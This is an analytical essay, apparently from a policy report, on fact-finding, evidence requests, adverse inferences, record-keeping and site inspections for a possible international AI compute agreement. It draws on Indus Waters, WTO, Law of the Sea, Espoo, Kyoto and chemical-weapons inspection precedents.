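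This is a good way to use technical staff, and an AI body could copy most of it. Its one obvious weakness is that all four specialists come from the French engineering firm where Lino's technical assistant is chief technical officer, so they may share habits and blind spots that nobody else in the process would notice. Pakistan accepted their independence but pointed out that they had no experience of designing this type of dam in the Himalayas. India, which withdrew from these proceedings too in mid-2025, made no comment.

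The treaty has worked much less well at deciding which body should hear a case. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for a neutral expert, over the same two dams. The World Bank, which has a role in appointing both, let both go ahead in 2022, while warning that running them at the same time posed "practical and legal challenges", as The Tribune reported.

The governments had reason to care who decided. In 2007 an earlier neutral expert, Raymond Lafitte, accepted low gates in India's Baglihar dam, partly because modern engineers use such gates to flush out sediment. In 2013 the Kishenganga court held that the treaty forbids India to drain a reservoir that far for flushing, except in an emergency. Profession alone does not explain the difference, but an engineer is likely to ask what a well-built dam needs, while a lawyer is likely to start with the text. If an AI agreement sent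 "technical" disputes to one body and "legal" disputes to another, governments would fight over the label in the same way. For example, counting the operations in a training run seems technical, but deciding which operations count involves interpreting the agreement.

### Specialists as judges

Under Annex VIII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, specialists can decide whole cases about fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and shipping. States nominate experts to lists kept by international organisations such as the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Each side in a dispute appoints two arbitrators, preferably from the relevant list, and the two sides jointly choose a president. The tribunal can also inquire into the facts alone, and those findings normally bind both sides.

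No state appears to have used special arbitration. Both sides must have accepted it, and if they have not chosen the same procedure, the case goes by default to ordinary arbitration, usually before lawyers. Governments may also feel safer with lawyers, whose past decisions they can read, than with a fisheries biologist who has never decided a case.

States have used a smaller version at least once. The Espoo Convention (UN Economic Commission for Europe, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, 1991) requires a state to notify its neighbours before it approves certain large projects. If the two sides disagree about whether a project is likely to cause serious harm across the border, either can send that question to a commission of three. Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president. The president must not be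 a citizen or resident of either country, work for either, or have dealt with the matter before. If a party refuses to appoint anyone, the Economic Commission's executive secretary can eventually make the appointment. The commission of three adopts the majority's view as its opinion and includes any dissent.

Romania asked for such an inquiry on 19 August 2004, because Ukraine was dredging a shipping canal through the Danube delta at Bystroe. Ukraine said that the canal was unlikely to do significant harm in Romania. The commission should have taken two months, or four at most, but by April 2005 it had stopped work for lack of money. The parties had to share its costs, and Romania had paid but Ukraine had not, according to UNECE (2005). Finding a president was also difficult enough that the Netherlands, Norway and Britain helped to identify candidates (UNECE, *Report of the Working Group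 on Environmental Impact Assessment*, 2007). Joost Terwindt, a Dutch professor, became president.

The commission reported unanimously on 10 July 2006, almost two years after the request, that significant harm across the border was likely. Scoop describes the commission's members as Ukrainian, Romanian and independent, so Ukraine's own expert had apparently rejected Ukraine's position. When a state's own expert joins a finding against it, the finding is about as persuasive as a fact-finding body can make it.

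The opinion did not stop the canal. Danube Watch's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) reports that a dredger was back at work on 4 November. The following May, Ukraine said it was still studying the opinion. According to UNECE's *Implementation Committee's findings and recommendations further to a submission by Romania*, there was nothing to study under the convention, because the opinion is a matter of fact that takes effect at once and that a party cannot challenge. The choice of members had worked well, but funding and follow-up were weak. In 2008 the member states at least dealt with the funding problem by allowing an advance of up to $20,000 to start an inquiry.

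### Experts without a vote

Article 289 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets a court or tribunal choose at least two scientific or technical experts to sit with it but not vote. The judges can do this at a party's request or on their own initiative. At the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, such experts would join the judges' private deliberations.

This ought to be useful. An expert in the room can tell a judge that she has misread a graph before the mistake reaches the judgment. Yet tribunals seem to avoid it. In the South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China, the tribunal needed to know how much damage Chinese island-building had done to coral reefs. It appointed three reef scientists under its ordinary rules of procedure, and they wrote a report on which both governments could comment. (China took no part in the case.)

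The tribunal was probably right to do it that way. If an expert says something wrong in private, neither side has a chance to correct it. The same is true of an engineer with a vote, such as Wheater, but he at least has to sign the award. In an AI case, a single wrong assumption about utilization could move a total across a threshold, so the governments should see any technical advice before the decision is final.

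### Separate chambers

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, had a Compliance Committee with two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch advised and helped states that were struggling. The enforcement branch decided whether an industrialised state had broken certain duties and could suspend it from emissions trading, so the branch's members needed legal experience.

Both branches normally started from the work of technical review teams, which checked each industrialised country's emissions figures. Team members could not be nationals of the country under review or have been nominated by it. A team that found a serious problem could raise it with the committee. If the state disputed the team's correction to its figures, the enforcement branch decided whether to apply it. Lawyers therefore made the final decision on some figures, but only after specialists had narrowed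 the dispute.

In 2007 a review team found that Greece's system for estimating its emissions no longer met the rules. The enforcement branch heard from Greece and some invited experts, ruled against Greece in April 2008 and suspended it from emissions trading. It restored Greece's rights that November, after Greece fixed the system. This was a fairly easy case, because Greece had good reason to want to trade again and nobody suspected it of hiding sources of emissions.

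The voting rules were also designed for political balance. If the enforcement branch could not reach consensus, a decision needed three quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the other members. A similar rule in a US–Chinese agreement would give each side a veto over every finding.

### The hormones case

In 2008 the Appellate Body had to decide how closely an expert can be connected to the subject of a dispute. The case, *Continued Suspension*, arose from a ban by the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO then) on meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. The United States and Canada had won an earlier case against the ban and imposed trade sanctions. Europe then carried out a new risk assessment, said its revised ban was lawful and challenged the sanctions.

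Much of the argument was about two scientific assessments, one by Europe and one by JECFA, a committee of scientists run jointly by the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO). JECFA had judged the hormones far less worrying than Europe had. Europe argued that JECFA's work relied on old data and did not suit these hormones.

The panel chose six scientific experts. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped to produce the JECFA assessments. Boisseau had chaired the committee's 1999 session on three of the hormones, and Boobis had drafted its report with one other scientist. Europe repeatedly objected to both men, but the panel kept them because they were distinguished and knew JECFA's work first-hand. They became its most active advisers. Boisseau answered 59 of the 62 written questions and Boobis answered 45, while the other four experts answered between 4 and 31 each.

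The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel should not have consulted either of them, because it had asked them to judge an assessment that attacked their own. Boisseau's answers showed the problem, since he repeatedly judged Europe's work by JECFA's conclusions. The Appellate Body did not doubt the two experts' ability, and it said that an expert can be expected to hold strong views.

The panel had a reasonable defence. Scientists often review work that contradicts their own, and JECFA reaches its conclusions by consensus, so neither man was the sole author of those conclusions. The Appellate Body replied that people who join a consensus naturally tend to identify with it, especially if they chaired the meeting. Europe's answer to the peer review argument, that journals do not normally send a paper to the person it attacks, is hard to dispute.

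The legal test is whether there are objective grounds for justifiable doubts about an expert's independence. An expert can fail it without being proved biased, but an objector still has to produce evidence. Europe also complained that Boobis had received money from pharmaceutical companies, but this objection failed because Europe had not shown that those companies had links to the makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. Boisseau had declared that he had no conflict of interest because he had worked as a civil servant. The Appellate Body thought this declaration inadequate because he should have listed the facts and let the panel draw the conclusion, but his CV contained enough of those facts.

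The Appellate Body said that this mistake could have been enough on its own to invalidate the panel's main findings on the science. It overturned those findings after examining other errors too, and could not decide from what remained whether Europe's ban was lawful. The ruling came almost four years after Europe had started the case. The same mistake might go uncorrected today, because the Appellate Body has stopped working and new appeals join what *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes as a long and stationary queue.

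The panel deserves some sympathy, though, because it had found only six available people with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of them.

The ruling leaves room for a compromise, because much of the trouble came from the breadth of the questions. An expert who helped to write an assessment can appear as a witness to explain its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, while someone else judges whether its critics are right. The same division should apply under an AI agreement. Suppose a government institute designs the agreed evaluations, and a state accused of misreporting a score replies that the test itself is faulty. The institute's staff will know the test best and should explain it to the panel, but someone else should advise the panel on whether it works.

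### Judges who cannot follow the science, and staff who write the decisions

Some lawyers doubt that generalist judges can handle such cases even with good advice. In 2010 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pollution from a pulp mill without appointing any experts of its own. Two of its judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, dissented. They wrote that the court was not equipped to weigh complex scientific evidence by itself, and they criticised the practice of consulting experts informally, out of the parties' sight. Both have also sat on Indus courts, where an engineer had a vote.

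The usual reply, that judges do not have to settle the science, is fair for trade but less convincing for AI. Under WTO food safety rules, a panel asks whether a government's evidence can support the measure it took, which is a narrower task than determining whether a hormone causes cancer. Courts also hear medical negligence cases every day without doctors on the bench. But if a state denies that a training run happened, nobody has made a reasoned decision for the panel to review, so the panel has to work out for itself what the chips were used for.

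Other critics worry about the permanent staff. Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc argued in *Who Guards the "Guardians of the System"?* (2022) that the WTO secretariat has more influence over rulings than most governments realise. Its staff propose panelists, brief them in writing on the issues, sit in on their discussions and draft much of the text. Panelists serve alongside other jobs, so a confident official who has worked on twenty earlier cases can easily steer them.

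Defenders of the secretariat say that the same staff keep rulings consistent and that panelists remain free to reject a draft. Dutch judges took a similar view of an arbitration in which former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won $50 billion from Russia. Russia produced a linguist who concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written most of several important parts of the award. The Hague Court of Appeal was willing to assume that the assistant had drafted parts of it, but held that this did not invalidate the award because the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text.

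A member's signature offers less protection if the member cannot check the work. A retired judge can tell whether a legal draft is sound, but not whether a staff member's script has counted the same chips twice. Lino's rule for the Indus models gives both governments the instructions and the data, which is a better safeguard than a promise that the members read everything carefully. At least one voting member should also be able to rerun the calculation.

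### Who could sit on an AI case

Most of the people who understand a frontier training run work for one of the few companies that might be under inquiry. Others used to, and many of them still hold shares, because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. Some of these companies also invest in others. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so an expert with shares in Google could gain or lose from a finding about Anthropic even if she has never worked there. A competitor's employee would also have a conflict of interest, since a finding against the accused company might help her own.

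The shortage is much worse for disputes over training runs and evaluations than for disputes over the first duty in the illustrative agreement, to declare large data centres. For data-centre disputes, the body mainly needs people who understand buildings, power supplies and cooling, and plenty of them have no stake in AI.

**Nationality bars** are the traditional safeguard against bias, but they suit AI disputes badly. In a dispute between the United States and China, barring citizens of both would exclude most of the people who have ever worked on a frontier model. It would also miss many important conflicts of interest, since a Canadian with OpenAI shares has a bigger stake in the outcome than an American professor who owns none. A bar still makes sense for the president, as under the Espoo Convention, and for government officials, though people will argue about who counts as an official.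 The United States objected to a WTO report, arguing that a member of the Appellate Body had links to a government, which WITA's *WTO dispute settlement* identifies as China's. Many Chinese AI researchers work at state universities and institutes, so the same objection could be raised against most of them.

**Cooling-off periods** make an expert wait between working for a company and judging it. In AI, a two-year wait could leave the body with people who have never seen the methods in dispute, though it would be unremarkable in most industries. The damage depends on the question, since someone who left in 2024 can probably still read job logs and calculate utilization but may not recognise a new training method. A shorter wait before serving, combined with the sale of all relevant shares, would lose less knowledge. The wait after serving should be longer, because the expert will have seen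 a company's secrets and a competitor might hire her to get them. The ban on the Indus modellers is permanent, which is tolerable because it covers only two dams. A lifetime ban on frontier AI work would end an expert's career, and even a two-year ban would probably require generous pay.

Standing rosters let states argue about who should serve before anyone has been accused. JECFA now recruits from one. The WHO fills its 2026 to 2030 roster through an open call and from the scientists on its own food safety panel, with an outside referee helping to review the applications. Experts must still declare their interests before each meeting, which is sensible because nobody can know, when a roster is drawn up, which company a dispute will involve. But rosters go out of date quickly, and governments tend to fill them with friends they can rely on. An AI roster would need new names every year and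 a limit on how many names a state can strike out, or there would again be objections to every candidate, as there were to all six for the beef panel.

**Paired national experts** are the most promising of these for a treaty between two rivals. Each government appoints someone it trusts, and neither expert has to be presented as neutral. If both examine the same logs and agree on a total, as the Ukrainian and Romanian experts agreed about the Danube, the accused state will find the result very hard to reject. If they disagree, they can at least be required to specify where they differ, for example over whether a cluster ran at 30% or 45% utilization. However, each expert may vote for their own side whatever the logs contain. The Russian admiral dissented in 1905, and an engineer whose employer depends on government contracts would be under at least as much pressure.

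A great deal would therefore depend on the third member. That member could be someone who runs a large computing centre for weather forecasting or particle physics. Such people know how to read a job log and how far real performance falls below peak speed, and many have never worked for an AI company. They would be much less help with evaluations, where nearly everyone with recent experience has worked for the companies, been paid by them or depended on them for access to the models.

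## Obtaining records, and what follows from refusal

A fact-finding body can judge only the evidence it receives. In an AI case, most of that evidence would be on the servers of the company under suspicion. A national court can send the police to search an office or fine a manager who withholds files, but an international body can do neither. It can ask for records, and if it receives none, it has to decide what to infer from the refusal.

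### Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules

Under Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules, a panel may seek information from any person or organisation it considers appropriate, including the governments in the dispute, private companies and states outside the case. According to the WTO's index of past rulings, the panel in a dispute over Turkish limits on textile imports put questions to the European Communities, which were not a party.

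A panel has to inform a member's government before approaching anyone in that member's territory, but the panel does not need the government's permission. That is the right rule for AI too, because if permission were required, a government could protect a company by not replying. However, the government, and probably the company, will learn from the notice which files the panel wants, so the panel should send it only after the duty to preserve those files has begun.

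Article 13 also provides that a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request. Canada once argued that this created no legal duty, but the Appellate Body disagreed in *Canada – Aircraft* (WTO, 1999). It read "should" as expressing an obligation, because a state free to ignore requests could stop a panel from finding the facts. An AI agreement could avoid the argument by using "shall".

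A panel may not reveal confidential information without formal authorisation from whoever supplied it. Suppliers sometimes want more protection. In a dispute about American copyright law, WTO arbitrators asked US copyright management organisations for data. One sent part of it, on condition that its lawyers could first check any document the arbitrators planned to publish. The arbitrators thought this might include their own award, so they did not use the data. An AI company would very likely ask for something similar. A body could reasonably let the company point out trade secrets in a draft, as long as the body made the final decision and the company had no say over the findings.

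The biggest gap in WTO panels' access to information comes from Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Panels can still work under this exception because few trade disputes depend on such information. If an AI agreement used the same wording, a government could withhold the logs of every large training run.

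### When a panel should ask

A panel can also decide not to ask, and it has no general duty to fill the gaps in a party's evidence. But it can be wrong to hold back. In *US – Large Civil Aircraft*, a European complaint about American support for Boeing, the panel refused to request information from the United States that the Europeans needed to make their case. The Appellate Body held that this was an error. It listed the points a panel should consider, especially when one side has asked it to make a request:

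- what information the panel needs to complete the record;
- who has it;
- whether there is another reasonable way to get it;
- why nobody has produced it;
- whether it is fair to ask the holder for it;
- whether the panel is likely to need it for a fair procedure and a proper ruling.

Suppose the accuser in an AI case has satellite pictures of a data centre and an estimate of its electricity use, and wants the logs of the jobs that ran there in March. Only the operator has the logs, and no other record would show as much. Most items on the list therefore favour a request. The operator will probably say that it withheld the logs because they contain trade secrets, so whether the request is fair depends largely on how well the body can protect those secrets. A request for every log since the building opened would be much harder to justify.

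A panel's request for data in a dispute over American cotton subsidies is a good model. Brazil had estimated the payments to cotton growers by a method that relied on an assumption, and only the US government had the data to test it. The panel first asked Brazil what it would calculate if it had the data. It then asked the United States for the data in a form that would let Brazil do the calculation. When the panel was accused of making Brazil's case, it answered largely by pointing out that it had not known what the result would be when it made the request.

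An AI body should likewise ask an accuser to explain, before it sees the logs, how it would calculate the total number of operations from them. The accuser then can't pick whichever method gives the highest figure afterwards. The operator also learns which parts of the logs it has to hand over and which it can keep back.

### The tobacco datasets

The closest trade precedent for obtaining AI logs and code is a dispute over an Australian law that required plain packaging for cigarettes. Several governments, including Ukraine and the Dominican Republic, challenged the law and submitted expert reports. Australia wanted the data behind the reports so that it could check the results.

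Australia first asked for the data behind Ukraine's reports from the private organisations that had collected it, without success. It then asked the panel to request the data from Ukraine. Ukraine was willing in principle, but said that the panel should be guided by its own needs, not Australia's. The panel made the request, noting that Ukraine had relied on the reports, that Australia had already tried the private organisations, and that special procedures were in place to protect secrets. Ukraine supplied the datasets and some of the computer code on 13 November 2014. It supplied more code on 28 November and 5 December, which suggests that the first delivery was not enough to reproduce the results.

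The request to the Dominican Republic is a more useful example for AI. On 10 November, Australia asked for data. The Dominican Republic agreed to hand over some of it, but said it needed a ruling from the panel to get the rest from private organisations. The panel issued one on 20 November, and the last of the data arrived on 12 December, 32 days after Australia's request. Companies may well want such a ruling, because a cloud provider that has promised its customers confidentiality can hardly give their records to anyone who asks, but can more easily defend complying with a formal request under a treaty.

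The panel refused a request by Ukraine and the Dominican Republic for data from Australia, because they had not shown that they had tried the research institutions or the contacts named in the publications. It also would not assume that the Australian government held the data just because public money had paid for the research. Similarly, a government that subsidises an AI laboratory may not have the laboratory's logs, so an AI agreement has to oblige each state to pass laws that let it obtain them.

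The tobacco case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the governments involved were using the data to support their own arguments and would have damaged their case by hiding it. A government that denies a training run has not relied on any dataset, so it has every reason to withhold the logs unless refusal has adverse consequences.

### Adverse inference in Canada – Aircraft

The usual consequence of refusal is an adverse inference. The leading WTO case, *Canada – Aircraft*, shows how the reasoning works and how easily a party can avoid the inference.

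Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional jets. One question was whether a Canadian state lender had financed a sale to the airline ASA on better-than-market terms. Brazil had two of ASA's public financial reports but not the full terms. Canada refused to give those terms to Brazil during consultations, and later to the panel.

Canada gave two reasons for refusing. It said that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if the other side does not effectively answer it. It also said that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. The Appellate Body rejected both reasons. Accepting the first would have let Canada decide for itself how strong the case against it was. The second was odd because Canada had proposed most of those procedures and then asked the Appellate Body to use them too.

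The Appellate Body held that a panel may draw an inference from a refusal, and that doing so is not a punishment. The refusal is one more fact, and the panel asks what all the facts together make it reasonable to conclude. In practice, a careful body would go through five steps:

1. It asks for a particular record.
2. It checks that the record probably exists, that the party has it, that it bears on the disputed fact and that it is not publicly available.
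3. It considers the party's reasons for refusing and offers protection for any real secrets.
4. It warns the party that a refusal may count against it.
5. If the party still refuses, it considers the refusal along with the rest of the evidence and decides whether the disputed fact follows.

Canada lost the argument over whether it had to produce the document, but its refusal did not lead to a finding of subsidy. The panel had declined to infer a subsidy because Brazil had made no attempt to show that the terms were below market rates. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" otherwise, but it found no legal error and let the result stand. Brazil was free to bring another case, and it did so in 2001 and won part of it.

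This is a poor incentive, because a government does better by refusing when the other evidence against it is thin and the missing record would be damaging. Treating every refusal as proof of the accusation would be worse, because a state could then have a rival found in breach by demanding something the rival could never release.

Annex V of the WTO's subsidy agreement sets out a sensible middle course for another category of subsidy. A panel "should" draw adverse inferences when a party fails to cooperate, and it can complete the record with the best information otherwise available. A representative of the Dispute Settlement Body advises the panel on whether the requests were reasonable and whether the parties made a proper effort to comply. If a party unreasonably withheld information that would have helped its own case, the panel should not ordinarily request it later. An AI agreement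 could adopt all of these rules. The last is especially useful because it discourages a government from waiting to see how the case develops before choosing which logs to release.

### Turkish rice and Albanian mines

In *Turkey – Rice*, decided in 2007, a panel did count a refusal against the accused country. The United States complained that Turkey was withholding the certificates that traders needed to import rice outside a special quota. Turkey denied this but refused to hand over documents about its decisions, citing confidentiality. The panel found that, for several periods from September 2003, Turkey had decided to deny the certificates or had failed to grant them. The main difference from the aircraft case is that the United States had brought evidence pointing to the disputed fact, so the panel could consider the refusal together with that evidence.

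In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. When the International Court of Justice decided the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and most of the evidence was likely to be in Albania. The court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The WTO's Appellate Body quoted this passage fifty years later.

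The court gave Britain latitude in the kind of evidence it could use, but required that the conclusion leave no room for reasonable doubt. It relied mainly on the close watch Albania had kept on the channel and on the findings of naval experts the court had sent to the coast, who concluded that properly placed lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court decided that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

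An accuser in an AI case would need similar latitude. It might have evidence of chip deliveries, new power lines and a cooling system much too large for ordinary cloud computing, but no document from inside the building. Each item has an innocent explanation, so a body that considered each one separately would dismiss them all, though together they could be persuasive.

In *Corfu Channel*, the court asked Britain for the naval orders behind its ships' voyage, and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal and judged the voyage by what the ships had done. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the court declined to order Serbia to produce uncensored minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and it drew no express inference from the censored passages. Judges seem most reluctant to hold a refusal against a state when the reason is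 military secrecy, which is also the reason a leading AI power is most likely to give.

### The Indus logbooks

In the current Indus case before the Court of Arbitration, India has taken no part and supplied nothing. One issue was how much water India may store for short periods at hydropower plants on rivers that flow into Pakistan. The limit depends partly on how India expects to run each plant. Pakistan argued that India used unrealistic forecasts to justify larger reservoirs, and that the operating logbooks of two existing plants, Baglihar and Kishenganga, would prove it.

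However, India had given the logbooks to the neutral expert in the parallel proceedings before it withdrew from those too. Pakistan therefore had copies that it could not show to the court without breaking the expert's confidentiality rules. On 9 January 2026, Pakistan asked the court what to do.

The treaty lets the court require either government to produce any papers it considers necessary. If a government refuses, the court "shall take formal note of it", which is a weak sanction. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 19* (2026), dated 29 January, gave India until 9 February to produce the logbooks or dispute which documents the order covered. The court held that the confidentiality of the expert's proceedings did not protect the original logbooks, because India had created them in the ordinary running of the plants and not for those proceedings. It also held that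 India could not refuse on the ground that it rejected the court's jurisdiction. If India did not comply, the court might order Pakistan to produce its copies or take another step, such as drawing an adverse inference.

The court held its hearing on 2 and 3 February without India. Pakistan eventually supplied the logbooks, having copies only because of the earlier proceedings. It applied to the neutral expert on 11 February, and by 5 March he had agreed, provided that the logbooks stayed confidential, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (2026). Pakistan filed them on 16 March, 46 days after the order to India, so the court never had to decide whether to draw an inference.

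The logbooks were less useful than Pakistan had hoped. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), issued on 15 May, the court noted that they lacked figures for the water flowing into the reservoirs at the time. The surveys of the reservoir beds were also not detailed enough, and Pakistan had measured India's use of the water inconsistently. Other reasonable methods gave higher figures for that use. The court said the material raised "considerable questions and concerns" about the size of the reservoirs. It made no finding on how much storage India had used, and did not need one, because this phase was about the general meaning of the treaty.

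A different part of the award is more useful to people drafting an AI agreement. Pakistan had asked the court to presume a breach whenever India failed to supply the required information about a planned dam. The court reached nearly the same result through the burden of proof. India wants to build the dam, so it has to show that the storage is within the limit. If it does not supply the information, it has not shown this, and the court does not need to guess what the missing files contain.

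An AI agreement could work the same way for declared data centres. A state would have to show, from records it had promised to keep, that the work done there stayed below the threshold or matched its declarations. Companies do lose records by accident, so the rule should cover only records that the agreement lists. Applying it to undeclared buildings would be unfair, because a state cannot be expected to prove that no warehouse on its territory contains AI chips.

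Neither an inference nor a burden of proof will persuade a government that rejects the whole process. On 31 August the court ruled that the Indus Waters Treaty remained in force, and it restricted the pouring of concrete at another Indian dam, Ratle. *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026) quotes the Indian foreign ministry as replying that the court's pronouncements "will have no effect" on India's projects.

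### Limits on requests and inferences

A WTO panel may seek evidence, but it may not make a party's case for it. The panel in the dispute over Japanese fruit testing broke this rule. The boundary between the two is not very clear. One panel said it would be wrong to seek information that it thought a party needed to prove its case. But in the Boeing dispute, the Appellate Body faulted the panel for not requesting evidence that would have given Europe a fair chance to prove its case.

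A workable rule would require the accuser to identify the breach and explain how the evidence would prove it. The body can then pursue evidence for and against that claim. If it asks for logs of a secret training run in March and finds signs of a falsified evaluation in May, it should need a new complaint before it rules on the evaluation. This limit makes sense for a panel that has to be neutral between two governments, but an inspectorate has a general duty to monitor and should be free to follow up whatever it finds.

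An inference from refusal also has to fit the rest of the evidence. Suppose a government refuses to hand over the logs of a data centre that has been running for three months. If power supply and delivery records indicate about 30,000 chips of the kind described earlier, the site could have reached 10^26 operations in that time, and the refusal makes it more likely that the chips were training a model rather than answering customers' questions. If the evidence indicates 5,000 chips, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 19 months, so the refusal could not justify finding that a three-month run crossed the threshold.

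Some innocent companies will also refuse to hand over records, because a competitor can learn a good deal about how a developer works from the logs of a frontier training run. A company might prefer an adverse finding to revealing that information. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of a violation when the body offers only to send copies to the other government. It is much stronger evidence if the company has also turned down a secure way to show a few agreed facts, such as an inspection under managed access. A body that wants to rely on a refusal should first make an offer that an innocent company could accept.

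### Records an AI agreement should require

A body cannot infer much from a failure to produce logs that nobody ever had to keep. The agreement therefore needs its own list of records. A minimum for the three duties in the illustrative agreement might look like this:

| Record | Why the body needs it | Minimum time to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of each AI chip in a declared data centre, with dates of arrival and departure | To know how many chips were available | Two years after the chip leaves |
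| For each large job: the chips used, start and end times, and any earlier job whose parameters it started from | To add up the operations and spot linked runs | Two years after the job ends |
| Electricity readings from a meter that the operator does not control | To check the job records against something independent | Two years |
| For each agreed evaluation: a hash of the model tested, the conditions, and the raw results of every attempt | To check that the reported score is the one the testers got | Two years after the model's last use |
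| The software needed to read and process these records | To let someone else repeat the calculation | As long as the records themselves |

The two years need to cover only the time between the event and a complaint, because the complaint would require any remaining records to be preserved. That time could easily exceed a year if the first sign of a secret training run is the finished model, or an employee who speaks up only after leaving the company.

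The job records also have to cover work far below the 10^26 threshold. If logging were required only from 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer could keep a 10^26-operation run out of the log by splitting it into three pieces, whereas a requirement starting at 10^24 would force a split into more than a hundred.

Storage should not be a serious objection. One reading a minute from each of 30,000 chips over a 96-day run comes to about four billion readings, or roughly 80 gigabytes at 20 bytes each. Checkpoints are much larger, and a single one for a model with a trillion parameters can take up more than ten terabytes. The agreement could ask for a few at set intervals and let the developer delete the others. Companies should not have to keep the content of customers' conversations under this duty, since the body only needs to know what the chips were doing.

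A simple test could help drafters avoid a gap like the missing inflow figures in the Indus case. Before they settle the list, they should give engineers sample records from an ordinary data centre and ask them to calculate the total number of operations. If the engineers cannot do it because something is missing, the drafters can add it while both governments are still cooperating.

None of this helps with a data centre that a government hides, because nobody there will keep records for inspectors. The body would have to rely on outsiders such as the chip maker, the freight company or the electricity supplier. Each party could require firms under its own laws to keep sales and delivery records for AI chips, but an agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. If the body asked TSMC in Taiwan where a shipment of chips went, TSMC could decline, and the body could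 not fairly hold the refusal against either party.

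## Inspecting sites while protecting secrets

A body that suspects logs are false may have to send inspectors to the building. The inspectors need to see enough to settle the accusation, while the host wants them to see nothing else. The Chemical Weapons Convention balances these interests in its rules for challenge inspections, which set out the procedure almost hour by hour.

### A challenge inspection from arrival to departure

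The OPCW picks the team from staff it has designated for this work and leaves out citizens of the accusing and accused states. The accusing state draws the boundary of the site on a map. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the boundary must run at least ten metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The inspection's time limits start when the team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport.

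| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary |
| 108 hours | The team gets access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |
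| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft of the final report |

If the accused state objects to the requested boundary, it can propose another that encloses the whole of the requested area. The two sides then have 72 hours at the site to negotiate. If they don't agree, the state's boundary stands, but the state must still give the inspectors access inside the original one by hour 108.

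Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits. They can film traffic and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. Five days is enough to drive away a stock of shells, but residues in soil and drains are much harder to remove.

Before the team goes in, the site's staff explain the layout and point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors write a plan of the areas they want to see, and they should begin with the least intrusive steps. The state can then protect things unrelated to chemical weapons. It can:

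- take papers out of offices and log off computers;
- put covers over equipment and displays;
- have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing all of them;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. Nobody can enforce these rules during the inspection. The inspectors can respond only through their report, which must assess how much access they got and how far it let them do their job. The accused state can ask the OPCW to take unrelated secrets out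 of the draft, but the OPCW decides whether to remove them.

The accuser can also send an observer, who follows the inspection, advises the team and may contact the accuser's embassy throughout. This should reassure the accuser, but it also puts one of the accuser's people near the site's secrets.

### IAEA safeguards and the gates at Votkinsk

IAEA inspectors mostly visit places that the state has declared. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that each facility has to list the type, quantity, form and exact location of its nuclear material, along with any changes since the last list. Inspectors compare the list with what they find. Between visits, they leave seals on containers and cameras in the rooms. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, the material they counted last time is presumably still there. The agency calls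 this continuity of knowledge.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify microscopic particles of uranium. The method is especially useful at places a state has not declared. The IAEA can visit some of these places under the Additional Protocol, through a procedure called complementary access. It used this power at two Iranian sites in 2020, after Iran had refused access for about seven months and the two sides had reached a deal in August. Crisis Group records that inspectors took samples at the first site and planned to visit the second. Laboratories later found particles of processed uranium in samples from both.

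Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked what came out of the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Russian factory assembled a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left in the same kind of canister. They could do this without entering the factory. START I, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also used round-the-clock monitoring. Its successor, New START, dropped this monitoring, possibly because it was expensive, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

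Of these methods, gate monitoring reveals the fewest secrets, but it works only if the banned object is too large for a person to hide in their clothing and carry out.

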